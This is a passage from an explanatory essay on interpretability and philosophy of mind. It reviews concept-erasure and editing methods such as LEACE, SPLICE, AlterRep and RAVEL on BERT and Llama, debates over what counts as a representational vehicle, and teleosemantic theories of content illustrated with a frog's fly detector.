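LEACE causes both kinds of failure here. It causes collateral damage by shrinking the animacy reading for most nouns from 1 to 0.2. It also leaves information about subjecthood in the vectors. The four kinds of noun still have different vectors, so a non-linear decoder could recover subjecthood perfectly, and the sign of the second number alone matches subjecthood for 90% of the nouns. A linear probe trained in the usual way learns none of this, because the average vector is now (0, 0) for both subjects and objects.

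*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains why this can happen. Making the group averages equal doesn't prevent a linear score from ranking members of one group above members of the other. LEACE and SPLICE also don't require the property to be unpredictable among inputs that share a value of the second property. After LEACE, for instance, animate subjects are at 0.2 and animate objects at 1.8, so a linear probe trained only on animate nouns would separate them perfectly. Noise would make this leftover information harder to recover.

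SPLICE restores the covariance with animacy largely by increasing the magnitude of the exceptions' animacy reading from 1 to 5. The reading for ordinary nouns is still only 0.56. Preserving a covariance is therefore a much weaker requirement than the control condition, which applies to individual vectors.

Holstege and colleagues tested both methods on the last layer of three Llama models, using unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". They wanted to remove the effect of gender stereotypes about occupations while keeping factual information about gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Before any edit, a one-unit increase in an occupation's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0. Both methods reduced this to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. They differed more in what they did to the corresponding figure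 for factual information:

| Model | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE always left a stronger factual effect than LEACE, but it still changed that effect. It raised the effect well above its original level in the two Llama 2 models and lowered it in Llama 3, so none of these edits left the factual information undisturbed.

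Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice between LEACE and SPLICE makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained on the edited vectors without a weight penalty. The two methods remove the same linear information and differ only in how they arrange what remains. This difference matters when the downstream system is fixed, as when researchers want to explain an existing model. SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

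Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent from a model's activations. Within one attention sub-layer, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as before. The edit also worsened the probe for redshift, which the researchers had not tried to erase, and that probe's performance recovered only partly.

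Non-linear erasure is harder to get right. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested a quadratic extension of LEACE on image data and found that it sometimes backfired, because the edit added complex patterns that networks could learn from. In the method from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), keeping fewer dimensions makes the erased property harder to recover, but also leaves less room for information about other properties.

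### Retraining the model to forget a property

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, change the network instead of editing its activations. They want to measure the effect of one concept, called the treated concept, while preserving correlated concepts, called control concepts. In their main example, they ask how much adjectives affect a classifier's judgment of the sentiment of political articles. The adjectives are the treated concept, and the politician is a control concept because writers choose different adjectives for different politicians.

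They continue training BERT on its original tasks with two additions. One output layer learns to predict the political figure, and BERT's parameters change to make this easier. Another learns to predict whether a hidden word is an adjective, and BERT's parameters change to make this harder. The total loss is:

loss = original tasks + control concept − λ × treated concept

The researchers then train one sentiment classifier on ordinary BERT and another on the retrained version, and compare their outputs. The estimated effect is the sum of the absolute differences between the label probabilities. If the probabilities of three labels are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with ordinary BERT and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 with the retrained one, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. To check such estimates, the researchers build datasets in which they can change the text itself, for example by turning "It's a lovely table"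 into "It's a table".

Feder and colleagues argue that INLP tends to overestimate a concept's effect because it has no control concepts. Their control term serves the same purpose as Harding's penalty. But their method retrains BERT, which can alter any of its parameters, so the result is weaker evidence about what a particular vector in the original network represents.

### A test on BERT

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured how well several methods change one property while preserving another. The test used Wikipedia sentences with a missing verb, similar to "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The methods were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and preserve that of the noun just before the gap ("keys").

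They judged each edit with separate validation probes, trained on sentences where the two numbers were independent. Completeness measures how close the probe's prediction for the target is to the intended one. The intended prediction is certainty about the new label when the edit changes the value, and equal probabilities when it removes the value. Selectivity measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes. Both range from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

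The table gives results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are gradient methods. RLACE removes directions found through adversarial training against a linear probe.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
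| AutoAttack | Changes the value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes the value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both measures. Stronger edits generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that after the supposed removal, the validation probe still gave one label a probability of about 0.83 on average.

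In the test sentences that have both nouns, the nouns' grammatical numbers share only about 0.02 bits of information. Correlation in the data therefore probably explains little of the lost selectivity, and most of the loss seems to come from the edits unintentionally changing other information in the vector.

The ranking was different in earlier layers. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in the earlier layers. If so, linear edits that succeed near the output may not work in those layers.

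They also measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb in the final layer. BERT originally chose the right form 98.6% of the time, and at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. This is strong evidence that BERT uses something in the edited directions, but weaker evidence that the subject's number alone was responsible, because the selectivity was 0.72.

### Removing a property or changing its value

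Critics of removal methods had already pointed out that information about the target often remained recoverable and that the edits damaged correlated properties. Some took this as a reason to distrust all probe-based edits. Canby and colleagues reply that the worst problems are specific to removal. In their experiments, AlterRep was far more reliable than INLP, even though both used the same probes.

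Their explanation is that removal creates a case that no sentence provides. We can replace "boy" with "boys", but the English subject in such a sentence is always singular or plural. The edited vector may therefore be unlike any that the validation probe or the later layers have received, and the outputs of both may be unreliable.

This is plausible, but it also weakens the comparison. If the validation probe responds unpredictably to unfamiliar vectors, a low completeness score doesn't show how much information is left. Removal also has a narrower target, because the edit has to bring the probe close to equal probabilities, while an edit that changes a value can push the vector any distance past the boundary. Unfamiliar vectors are still a good reason to prefer changing values when the aim is to explain behaviour, because the network's later layers can't be retrained.

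Changing a property's value also affects properties correlated with it. *MidSteer* (2026) describes a counterpart to LEACE that reverses a property's covariance with the activations instead of removing it. If we make the smallest such edit to our nouns, an animate subject moves from (1, 1) to (−1, −0.6). It now looks like an object but also looks inanimate, because objects usually are.

### Changing one fact about a city

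Newer tests use larger models and facts about the world. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could change one attribute of a city in Llama 2 7B while preserving the others. Given "Paris is in the continent of", the model normally continues with "Europe". They replaced part of the vector for "Paris" with the corresponding part of the vector for "Tokyo". If that part represents only the continent, the model should answer "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

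The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average. *RAVEL* also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and the figures below are averages over all five types:

| What the method swaps | Score on new names or words | Score on new prompts |
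|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Latents from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions trained to change one attribute (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions trained to change one attribute and preserve the others (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50, because it would preserve every attribute and change none, so even the best scores are modest. Training the directions to preserve other attributes helped, as we would expect from Harding's penalty, although MDAS applies its penalty to the model's answers instead of to probes.

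Some attributes were much easier to separate than others. MDAS could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Correlation can't fully explain this, because Huang and colleagues describe latitude and longitude as less correlated than country and continent, or country and time zone. But latitude and longitude are both numbers, so the model may use some of the same components to output them. Country and language might be hard to separate because the model works out the language from the country in a later layer. In that case, changing the country would change the language even if the two had separate directions in the edited vector.

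The results also depended on the layer. The Iso score for country rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16, so the same fact may be easier to change on its own later in the network. *MIB* (2025) repeated the test for country, continent and language on several models, and generally found that methods could separate the three, though the results for Llama 3 were weaker. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted the test for sparse autoencoders, to try to make a model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French.

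## Is it one vehicle with several contents, or several vehicles in one vector?

Harding's claim that several contents can share a vehicle depends on what counts as one vehicle. Philosophers have proposed several answers, which we can compare by applying each to the two-unit code for grammatical number and sentiment. The code represents singular positive sentences as (1, 1), singular negative ones as (1, −1), plural positive ones as (−1, 1) and plural negative ones as (−1, −1).

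We can't simply identify vehicles by what they represent. Rupert (1998), in *On the relationship between naturalistic semantics and individuation criteria*, explains that this begs the question for philosophers who want to say what gives a representation its content, because they need a way to pick out the vehicle without mentioning the content. Shared content is also a poor guide to whether two representations share a vehicle. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, points out that someone who reasons about a geometrical figure in plain view may use a different vehicle from someone who only imagines it.

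### The whole activation pattern

Harding's vehicle is the activation pattern h(D), which here consists of all four vectors. It carries one bit about each property, so there is one vehicle with two contents. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees doesn't change this.

But Harding's framework lets researchers choose which component of the network to study. If they choose the first unit, the pattern is {1, −1}, which carries information only about number. The second unit's pattern carries information only about sentiment, so the same network has two vehicles with one content each. In the rotated code, studying the units one at a time doesn't separate the contents, because each unit carries half a bit about number and half a bit about sentiment.

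The definition of h(D) also leaves out which sentence produced which vector. Another network could use the same four vectors, but with the first unit tracking sentiment and the second tracking number. Its h(D) would be the same set, yet (1, −1) would go with plural positive sentences instead of singular negative ones. Harding holds that content supervenes on the vehicle, meaning that contents can't differ unless vehicles do. For that to be true of these two networks, the vehicle must include something besides the set of vectors, such as how the network produces them.

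### Clusters

In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) proposes that the vehicles are clusters of activation vectors, an idea Shea returned to in a 2007 article. The proposal replaces the older assumption that the basic vehicles are single units. Two networks that learn the same task from different starting weights usually end up with quite different units, so describing single units can't explain why both succeed.

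Shea sets four conditions for a better description. It should ignore the details of particular weights and activations, capture the mechanism by which the network does its task, apply to different networks trained on that task, and help explain how a network handles new inputs. A description in terms of clusters can meet all four. Training tends to gather a layer's vectors into fairly distinct groups, and the next layer treats nearby vectors similarly. New inputs often fall into the existing groups. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to identify speech sounds from text, the hidden layer's clusters separated vowels from consonants, although the training labels were individual sounds.

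For Shea, a cluster's content is the task-relevant property that its inputs share and that distinguishes them from inputs in other clusters. With many sentences and a little noise, our code would have four clusters, one around each vector. Each cluster would be a vehicle with one content, such as "singular and positive", and there would be no vehicle for "singular" alone.

Grouping the clusters into larger ones doesn't reliably help. Each vector is 2 away from both the one that differs only in number and the one that differs only in sentiment, so distance gives no reason to group by either property. If the first unit's values were 3 and −3, the two singular clusters would be 2 apart and at least 6 from the plural ones. Coarser clustering would then produce one cluster for "singular" and one for "plural", but no level of clustering would produce one for "positive".

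Now suppose that the training data contained no plural positive sentences, so there are only three clusters, and that the network later produces (−1, 1) for such a sentence. On the more radical of Shea's two versions, every vector in a cluster counts as the same vehicle, much as a computer treats a range of voltages as a 0. The new vector is outside every cluster, so it has no vehicle. On the modest version, the basic vehicles are the centres of the clusters, and other vectors get their content by combining them. This works here:

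(−1, −1) + (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (−1, 1)

The sum starts with "plural and negative" and adds the difference between positive and negative. It gives the right answer because that difference is the same for singular and plural sentences, which means sentiment has its own direction.

### Directions and subspaces

If the vehicles are directions, our code has two, (1, 0) for number and (0, 1) for sentiment. In the rotated code they are diagonal, but there are still two. Some properties may need a subspace with more than one dimension. For example, a network might store the hour of the day as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

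Directions may seem too numerous to be vehicles, because even a plane contains infinitely many. Along the direction of (2, 1), for example, the reading of a vector (x₁, x₂) is 2x₁ + x₂, so the readings for our four vectors are 3, 1, −1 and −3. These all differ, so this one direction carries a full bit about number and a full bit about sentiment. The same is true of every direction in the plane except those at multiples of 45 degrees to the axes. If carrying information were enough to make a direction a vehicle, the code would have infinitely many vehicles, nearly all with both contents.

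A natural reply is that only the directions the downstream system uses should count as vehicles. Suppose that later layers choose "is" when the first unit is positive and "are" when it is negative. They use the direction (1, 0), because the verb depends only on the vector's component along it. Pushing the vector and watching the verb isn't enough to find this direction, because a large enough push along (2, 1), or any other direction except (0, 1), also changes the verb. This reply also meets Rupert's requirement, since the later layers' weights determine which direction they use, regardless of what it represents. Landau and Keren likewise suggest that analysing the mechanisms of large language models could help to identify their vehicles, because it shows which later parts use a representation.

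The reply narrows the choice less in a large network. If the next layer has 10,000 units and each computes its own weighted sum of the activations, the network reads up to 10,000 directions, which is probably more than the number of properties a researcher would want to name. A single "number direction" would have to summarise what many of those units do together.

If we count only the directions in use, one direction can also have two contents. Suppose another network produces the same four vectors, but its later layers read only t = 2x₁ + x₂. They can still recover both properties with two ReLUs and a subtraction, as a decoder could from the single unit with the value 2a + b. We could distinguish this network from one that reads the two units separately by changing the vector from (1, 1) to (2, −1). Since t is still 3, the network that reads only t still classifies the sentence as positive,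 while the other now classifies it as negative.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes something similar in small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction identifies the symbol, and its order of magnitude identifies the symbol's position in the sequence. When a symbol occurs twice, the network stores both occurrences along the same line, at different orders of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that had been found to store a variable non-linearly.

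### Neurons that respond to several variables

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty counting vehicles, because many neurons respond to several variables at once, a property called mixed selectivity. The units in our rotated code are a simple example, since each responds to both number and sentiment.

Burnston's *Contents, vehicles, and complex data analysis in neuroscience* (2020) discusses a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched a field of moving coloured dots and then looked left or right. A cue indicated whether to choose by the main direction of movement or by the main colour. Most of the cells recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, and no group responded to motion alone.

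The researchers therefore analysed the population as a whole. They found the combinations of cells along which activity varied most, kept the first 12, and used them to define an axis for each of the four variables. Motion and colour both affected the population in every kind of trial, but only the relevant one consistently pushed it towards a particular choice. A recurrent network trained on the same task worked similarly. In a trial about colour, a brief pulse of colour moved the network's state to a new place on the path towards a choice, whereas a pulse of motion displaced the state only briefly before it returned to where it had been on the path.

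Shea, in a 2018 book, describes the inputs in this experiment as one vehicle with two dimensions of variation, motion and colour, and the cue as a second vehicle. Burnston asks why the inputs aren't two vehicles, or why the inputs and cue aren't one vehicle with three dimensions. The location of the cells can't settle this, because the analysis defines every axis using the whole population. Burnston is arguing against the broader view that each content in an algorithm has its own part of the brain, and that each step of the algorithm is a causal link between such parts.

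Burnston still thinks vehicles are real. On his proposal, two contents have distinct vehicles if variation in each has its own effect on the system's dynamics, and if those effects enable the system to do its task. The vehicles can overlap completely in space. In our rotated code, changing a sentence from singular to plural moves the vector by (−1.41, −1.41), and changing it from positive to negative moves it by (1.41, −1.41). There are two vehicles if later layers must use both changes to do the task, but sentiment has no vehicle if those layers only select "is" or "are", since that task depends only on number.

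The proposal mentions contents, so it may seem to break Rupert's rule. Burnston could avoid this by referring instead to task variables such as motion and colour, which experimenters can define without deciding what the cells represent. A more serious problem is that the proposal makes it very hard for two contents to share a vehicle. The network that reads only t would have two vehicles, because number and sentiment affect its output differently, even though both affect it only through the single value t.

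### Operations on the network

Geiger, Harding and colleagues begin with an algorithm that might explain what a network does. They ask whether changes to the network's activations have the same effects as changes to the algorithm's variables. They argue that we sometimes have to think of a vehicle in terms of the operation that puts the network into the state of representing something.

The main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers trained a network on this task and looked for sets of neurons that stored these intermediate results. They found none, but they did find both results after rotating the space of a hidden layer.

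The obvious algorithm for our code has one variable for number and one for sentiment, which gives two vehicles. The operation "make it plural" changes the first unit from 1 to −1, or lowers both units by 1.41 in the rotated code. It doesn't change sentiment, and we can perform it before or after "make it negative" with the same result.

However, the same four vectors also fit an algorithm with different variables. Let "match" be yes for singular positive and plural negative sentences, and no for the others. Number and match together determine sentiment, so an algorithm can use match instead of sentiment as its second variable. In this algorithm, making a sentence plural while keeping match fixed moves (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which also changes the sentiment. There are still two vehicles, but they are different from those in the first algorithm.

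A 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues generalises the problem. If researchers may redescribe the activations in any way they like, then any network that solves a task and meets some mild technical conditions implements every algorithm for that task that could fit inside it. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal sense of "implements", because each redescription gives researchers a way to control the network. But they also want an explanation to predict what the network will do with new inputs, and they expect contrived redescriptions to fail at that.

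Allowing only linear redescriptions would rule out "match", because no weighted sum of the two units separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the other two vectors. The case for this restriction depends partly on whether linear variables predict behaviour better, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of system.

### Relations between activations

A language model may have more than one kind of vehicle. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that directions carry some contents and relations between vectors carry others. Attention heads use such relations by comparing the vectors of different words with dot products.

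In our code, the dot product of two vectors is 2 if the sentences agree in both number and sentiment, 0 if they agree in one, and −2 if they agree in neither. A head that used only the first unit would get 1 if the sentences agree in number and −1 if they don't. If the vectors belonged to words, this comparison could help the model match a verb to its subject. Neither vector alone carries the information that the two agree.

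If every relation counted as a vehicle, relational vehicles would also be too easy to find, since any two vectors have a dot product. Mallory requires an operation that exploits the relation. A typical recurrent network compresses its input so far into a single vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of two earlier words, so their dot product isn't a vehicle in such a network. On this view, our code has no relational vehicles when the network processes one vector at a time, and it gains one for each kind of comparison the network makes.

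### Superposition as sharing a vehicle

The philosopher Tim van Gelder defined distributed representation by the sharing of vehicles. His thesis, *Distributed Representation*, describes superposition as representing several contents over the same space, so that a single point represents all of them at once. The idea also covers a network's weights, since one set commonly stores many associations between inputs and outputs, as *Distributed vs. local representation* notes.

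Whether our code is superposed in this sense depends on what "the same space" means. If it means the whole layer, every vector superposes number and sentiment. If it means the units that each content needs, only the rotated code superposes them, because there each content needs both units. We therefore need a way of counting vehicles before we can apply van Gelder's definition, so the definition can't provide one. Neither the rotated nor the unrotated code has superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense, which requires the directions to overlap.

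LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes van Gelder's view that superposition covers "virtually all paradigm cases of distribution". It adds that superposition doesn't always distinguish neural networks from traditional symbolic systems, for instance when a network represents a concept as a collection of features.

The proposals give these counts for the four vectors:

| What counts as a vehicle | How many | What they represent |
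|---|---|---|
| The layer's whole activation pattern | 1 | Number and sentiment |
| A cluster | 4 | One combination each, such as "singular and positive" |
| A direction that later layers read | 2, or 1 if they read only t | Number and sentiment |
| A distinct effect that serves the task | 2, or 1 if the task needs only number | One property each |
| An operation that sets a variable | 2 | Number and sentiment, or number and match |
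| A relation that attention reads | 0 for a single vector | Agreement between two vectors |

### When are two patterns the same vehicle?

Many philosophers hold that vehicles are real even if content is partly a matter of interpretation. One argument is that neuroscientists can find the same pattern again at other times, in other brains and with other instruments. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, objects that there is no agreed measure for deciding whether two patterns are the same. If the vehicle is a group of active neurons, it is unclear whether a second group must have the same arrangement, the same connections or the same downstream targets to count as the same vehicle. If the vehicle is a series of electrical spikes, sameness might depend on either their timing or their average rate.

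The problem is easy to reproduce with our code. Compare the original with the rotated version, and with a stretched version in which the second unit's values are 10 and −10:

| Way of comparing | Original and rotated | Original and stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Which properties each unit responds to | Different | Same |
| Distances between the four vectors | Same | Different |
| Whether an invertible linear map turns one into the other | Same | Same |

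All three comparisons are reasonable, and nothing in the vectors themselves says which to use.

Neuroscientists get around the problem by coarse-graining, which means ignoring some of the variation. They might smooth a series of spikes or average over a group of animals. Mace accepts this as good scientific practice but not as evidence that the vehicles are real, because coarse-graining can treat different vehicles as one or discard details the brain uses.

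Mace argues that a better instrument wouldn't solve the problem, because we could check that it detects real vehicles only if we already knew which patterns those are. Manipulating a pattern and observing the effect on behaviour seems more promising, but in the brain this usually changes several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them is the vehicle. *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* gives the example of memory, where the candidates include molecules, synapses and groups of neurons. Mace distinguishes uncertainty about which candidate is the vehicle from uncertainty about where a single candidate begins and ends. She regards both as gaps in our knowledge and as a good reason to be pragmatic about vehicles.

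The part of the argument that rests on crude interventions is weaker for artificial networks. Researchers can record every activation and change a vector along one direction while holding everything else fixed, so they can find out whether later layers read two units separately or read only t.

This access still doesn't tell them how to compare two networks. They could count two patterns as the same vehicle if later layers respond to both in the same way, but the result depends on whether they can rotate one pattern first. The vector (0, 1.41) means "singular and positive" in the rotated network. If we copy it into the original network unchanged, the first unit is 0 and the verb is undecided. If we rotate it back first, the original network responds correctly. Whether to allow the rotation depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to swap parts between networks shouldn't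 allow it, while someone who wants to explain what the two networks have in common should, as Shea's third condition suggests. Pragmatism therefore seems right for comparisons between networks, but there may still be a fact about which directions a particular network reads.

### What depends on the count

Harding's warning about correlation holds however we count vehicles. Number and sentiment are uncorrelated in our four sentences under any definition of a vehicle. The count affects Harding's further point that two correlated properties can have different vehicles. If a vehicle is a layer's whole pattern, the properties must be in different components, such as a layer and an attention head, but if a vehicle is a direction, they can be in the same layer.

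If a network reads its two units separately, "one vehicle with two contents" and "two vehicles in one vector" describe the same facts at different levels of detail. Under either description, setting the first unit to 0 should leave the verb undecided and the sentiment unchanged. Harding's use criterion requires this kind of edit, because researchers must make number less certain without disturbing other properties. So whenever two contents in one vector meet that criterion, researchers can change some aspect of the vector for one content and not the other, and they can call that aspect a separate vehicle.

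In the network that reads only t, by contrast, the verb is undecided only when t is 0, and then the sentiment is undecided too, so no edit can erase number while keeping sentiment clear. Researchers can still switch number from singular to plural without changing the sentiment, by subtracting 4 from t. In this network, then, the claim that two contents share a vehicle has a testable consequence. A failed attempt to erase one property selectively is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use that property.

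Most of the evidence on large models doesn't answer this question. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, the centroids for sentence template and meaning are nearly perpendicular. This shows how the vectors vary, but not which directions the later layers use.

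## If two properties always occur together, which one does the network represent?

The methods for separating correlated properties depend on exceptions, such as inanimate subjects, and sometimes there are none. Suppose someone trains a network to fill the gap in sentences like "The dogs ___ chasing the cat" with "is" or "are". The corpus has no passives, no questions and no sentences like "The tent sleeps four", so every subject is an agent and vice versa. One unit has the value 1 for the noun that is both and 0 for the other noun. Does the unit represent being the subject or being the agent?

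If two properties, such as subjecthood and agency, always occur together in the corpus, their labels are identical, so probes can't show which one the network represents. Conditional mutual information and partial correlation can't either, because they also require cases where one property occurs without the other. The interventions that Harding recommends are impossible here too, because any probe for subjecthood is also a probe for agency, so no edit can make the probe less certain about one without affecting its certainty about the other.

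### The frog's detector

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the example of a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies it can eat. Some state in the frog's brain links seeing such a thing to the tongue strike, but this state could represent flies, food or small dark moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a version by Jerry Fodor, who assumes, unrealistically, that in the frog's environment all flies are small dark moving things and vice versa.

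The choice between the two properties determines what counts as a mistake. When the frog snaps at an air-gun pellet, its state is wrong if it represents food but right if it represents small dark moving things.

In the corpus, the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so the unit could represent being the first noun, being the subject or being the agent.

Most of the proposed answers are teleological theories, on which the content of a state depends on its function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped the animal's ancestors to survive, and it keeps that function even when it fails. A state can likewise have the function of occurring when there is food, and still occur when there is none. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* mentions reinforcement learning and explicit design as sources of functions besides evolution,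 so a trained network could have them too. Harding notes a complication for language models, which often go through several training stages with different objectives and then perform tasks that were not the objective of any stage.

### What the state is useful for

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, determines what a state represents by finding the correlation that best explains how the system succeeds at its task and why evolution or learning preserved its behaviour. Frogs with the detector survived because it helped them catch flies, and catching other dark specks would not have fed them. The detector's state therefore represents something like a fly at a particular location.

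Which property the network represents depends on its task. An English verb agrees with its subject whether or not the subject is doing anything, so the unit's correlation with subjecthood explains why the network produces "is" and "are" correctly. If the task were instead to answer "Who did it?", the unit's correlation with agency would explain the network's success. Two networks could therefore have identical activations with different contents.

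This reasoning relies on the fact that English verbs agree with subjects, whether or not those subjects are agents. The corpus doesn't reveal this, because its verbs agree with agents just as reliably as with subjects. Shea can still choose between the two properties because causal explanations distinguish properties that always occur together. If the speakers had made a noun the subject but not the agent, the verb would still have agreed with it. Someone who, like Harding, defines the task only as a set of inputs and a measure of success can't appeal to sentences that aren't in the corpus.

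The choice of explanation is also open to dispute. Egan has objected that Shea's account includes an unacknowledged pragmatic element, and Shea has replied to this objection in a response to reviewers.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan reaches similar conclusions by treating a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. Its content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains the consumer's survival. In the frog, the consumer is the system that controls the tongue, and its job is to provide food. The content is therefore that there is food, even though the frog can't see whether something is nutritious. In a passage quoted in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, Millikan argues that anything else the signal might indicate is irrelevant.

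In the network, the later layers are the consumer. If they use the unit only to choose between "is" and "are", they need it to mark the subject. If some of them also use it to answer "Who did it?", they need it to mark the agent too, and the unit would seem to have both contents.

Critics object that this makes contents too specific. An infected fly wouldn't have helped the frog's ancestors, so the frog's state would have to represent uninfected food. The same problem arises for the network if its corpus contains typing errors. Marking the subject led to the right answer only when the writer had made the verb agree, so the unit would have to represent the subject of a sentence without a typing error. Millikan replies that the producer must be able to detect the condition a state represents, and a frog's eye receives no sign of infection. Likewise, nothing in the rest of the sentence tells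 the network that the missing verb was mistyped. But Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, cites an argument by Manolo Martínez that producers can generally detect such specific conditions in the relevant sense.

### What the detector responds to

On Karen Neander's theory, by contrast, a sensory state represents whatever selection shaped the system to respond to. A frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have shaped it to do so. The frog's state therefore represents a small dark moving thing.

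Paul Pietroski's imaginary species, the kimu, illustrates the disagreement. Kimu like seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorfs. On Neander's theory, the state that leads them uphill represents red, while on Millikan's it represents the absence of snorfs, even though a kimu would walk straight up to a red flag surrounded by snorfs. Pietroski thinks this result counts against Millikan's theory. Shea accepts the result for creatures this simple and suggests that our contrary intuitions come from imagining that kimu consciously see red.

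If the early layers of our network respond only to word order, Neander's approach suggests that the unit represents being the first noun. But the same reasoning might imply that the frog's brain represents the pattern of light on its retina, which is even less plausible. Neander excludes the light because the frog responds to it as a means of responding to the object, not vice versa. The network might similarly respond to the first noun as a means of responding to the subject, in which case the unit would represent being the subject after all. Neander's theory covers only sensory perception, so it's unclear how far it applies to a language model.

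Bergman also describes Martínez's observation that choosing between these contents involves a trade-off. Suppose 80 of every 100 things the frog snaps at are food. If the frog's state represents small dark moving things, the state is correct all 100 times, but a correct state leads to a meal only 80% of the time. If the state represents food, it is correct only 80 times, but every correct state can lead to a meal. In Fodor's version, where the properties always occur together, both figures would be 100%, so the trade-off would give no reason to prefer either content.

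### Is there always an answer?

Like Harding, Bergman accepts that content can be indeterminate, at least in simple creatures. The frog detects small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to eat. The full explanation of why the detector evolved includes all three properties, and Bergman sees no need for a theory to select one.

Bergman mainly argues that philosophers disagree about both which answer a good theory should give and how to reach it. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen attempts to deal with the problem. Bergman thinks the best explanation for this disagreement is that there is no single right answer.

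The disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theorists may be trying to explain different things. Neander asks which contents suit the scientific study of vision, while Carolyn Price, who defends a theory similar to Millikan's, asks which contents make behaviour rational. Each question could have a definite answer.

Shea also accepts some indeterminacy in content. A frog's brain is probably too simple to distinguish flying insects from flying nutritious objects. We could say that its state has both contents, or that it represents a single property that we have no exact word for.

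Fewer interpretations work in more complex systems, because the contents of their parts have to fit together. Shea discusses the experiment in which monkeys judged the colour or motion of moving dots. One state might represent that most of the dots are red, or that the colour density is predominantly red. The state for the context might represent that the reward depends on the colour of most dots, or on the predominant colour density. Either reading works if we apply it to both states, but mixing the two explains the monkey's choice poorly. Similarly, if a later unit in our network represents that the subject is plural, it makes more sense to interpret the earlier unit as marking the subject than the agent.

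### Testing the network on a passive

The three properties of our nouns are easy to separate outside the corpus:

| Sentence | First noun | Subject | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is chasing the cat | dog | dog | dog |
| The cat is chased by the dog | cat | cat | dog |
| Which cat is the dog chasing? | cat | dog | dog |

We can give the trained network the last two sentences and see which noun the unit marks. If it marks "cat" in both, it is following the first noun. If it marks "cat" and then "dog", it is following the subject, and if it marks "dog" in both, it is following the agent. The remaining combination, "dog" and then "cat", would suggest that we overlooked another property. A consistent pattern across many different sentences would be good evidence, but a single passive isn't enough, since the network might respond arbitrarily to an unfamiliar construction.

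The network's mistakes can provide the same evidence. The right word in "The cats ___ chased by the dog" is "are". If the network consistently chooses "is" in sentences like this, and "are" when one cat is chased by several dogs, it is probably using the agent's number. A network that used the number of either the subject or the first noun would choose correctly.

However, the mistake doesn't settle what the unit represents. On Shea's or Millikan's theory, the unit's function was to mark the subject, so it misrepresents "dog" as the subject. On a theory like Neander's, it may correctly represent "dog" as the agent, while the later layers wrongly use the agent to choose the verb. The frog example raises the same difficulty. Everyone agrees that the frog snaps at pellets, but people who disagree about what the frog's state represents also disagree about whether that state is mistaken.

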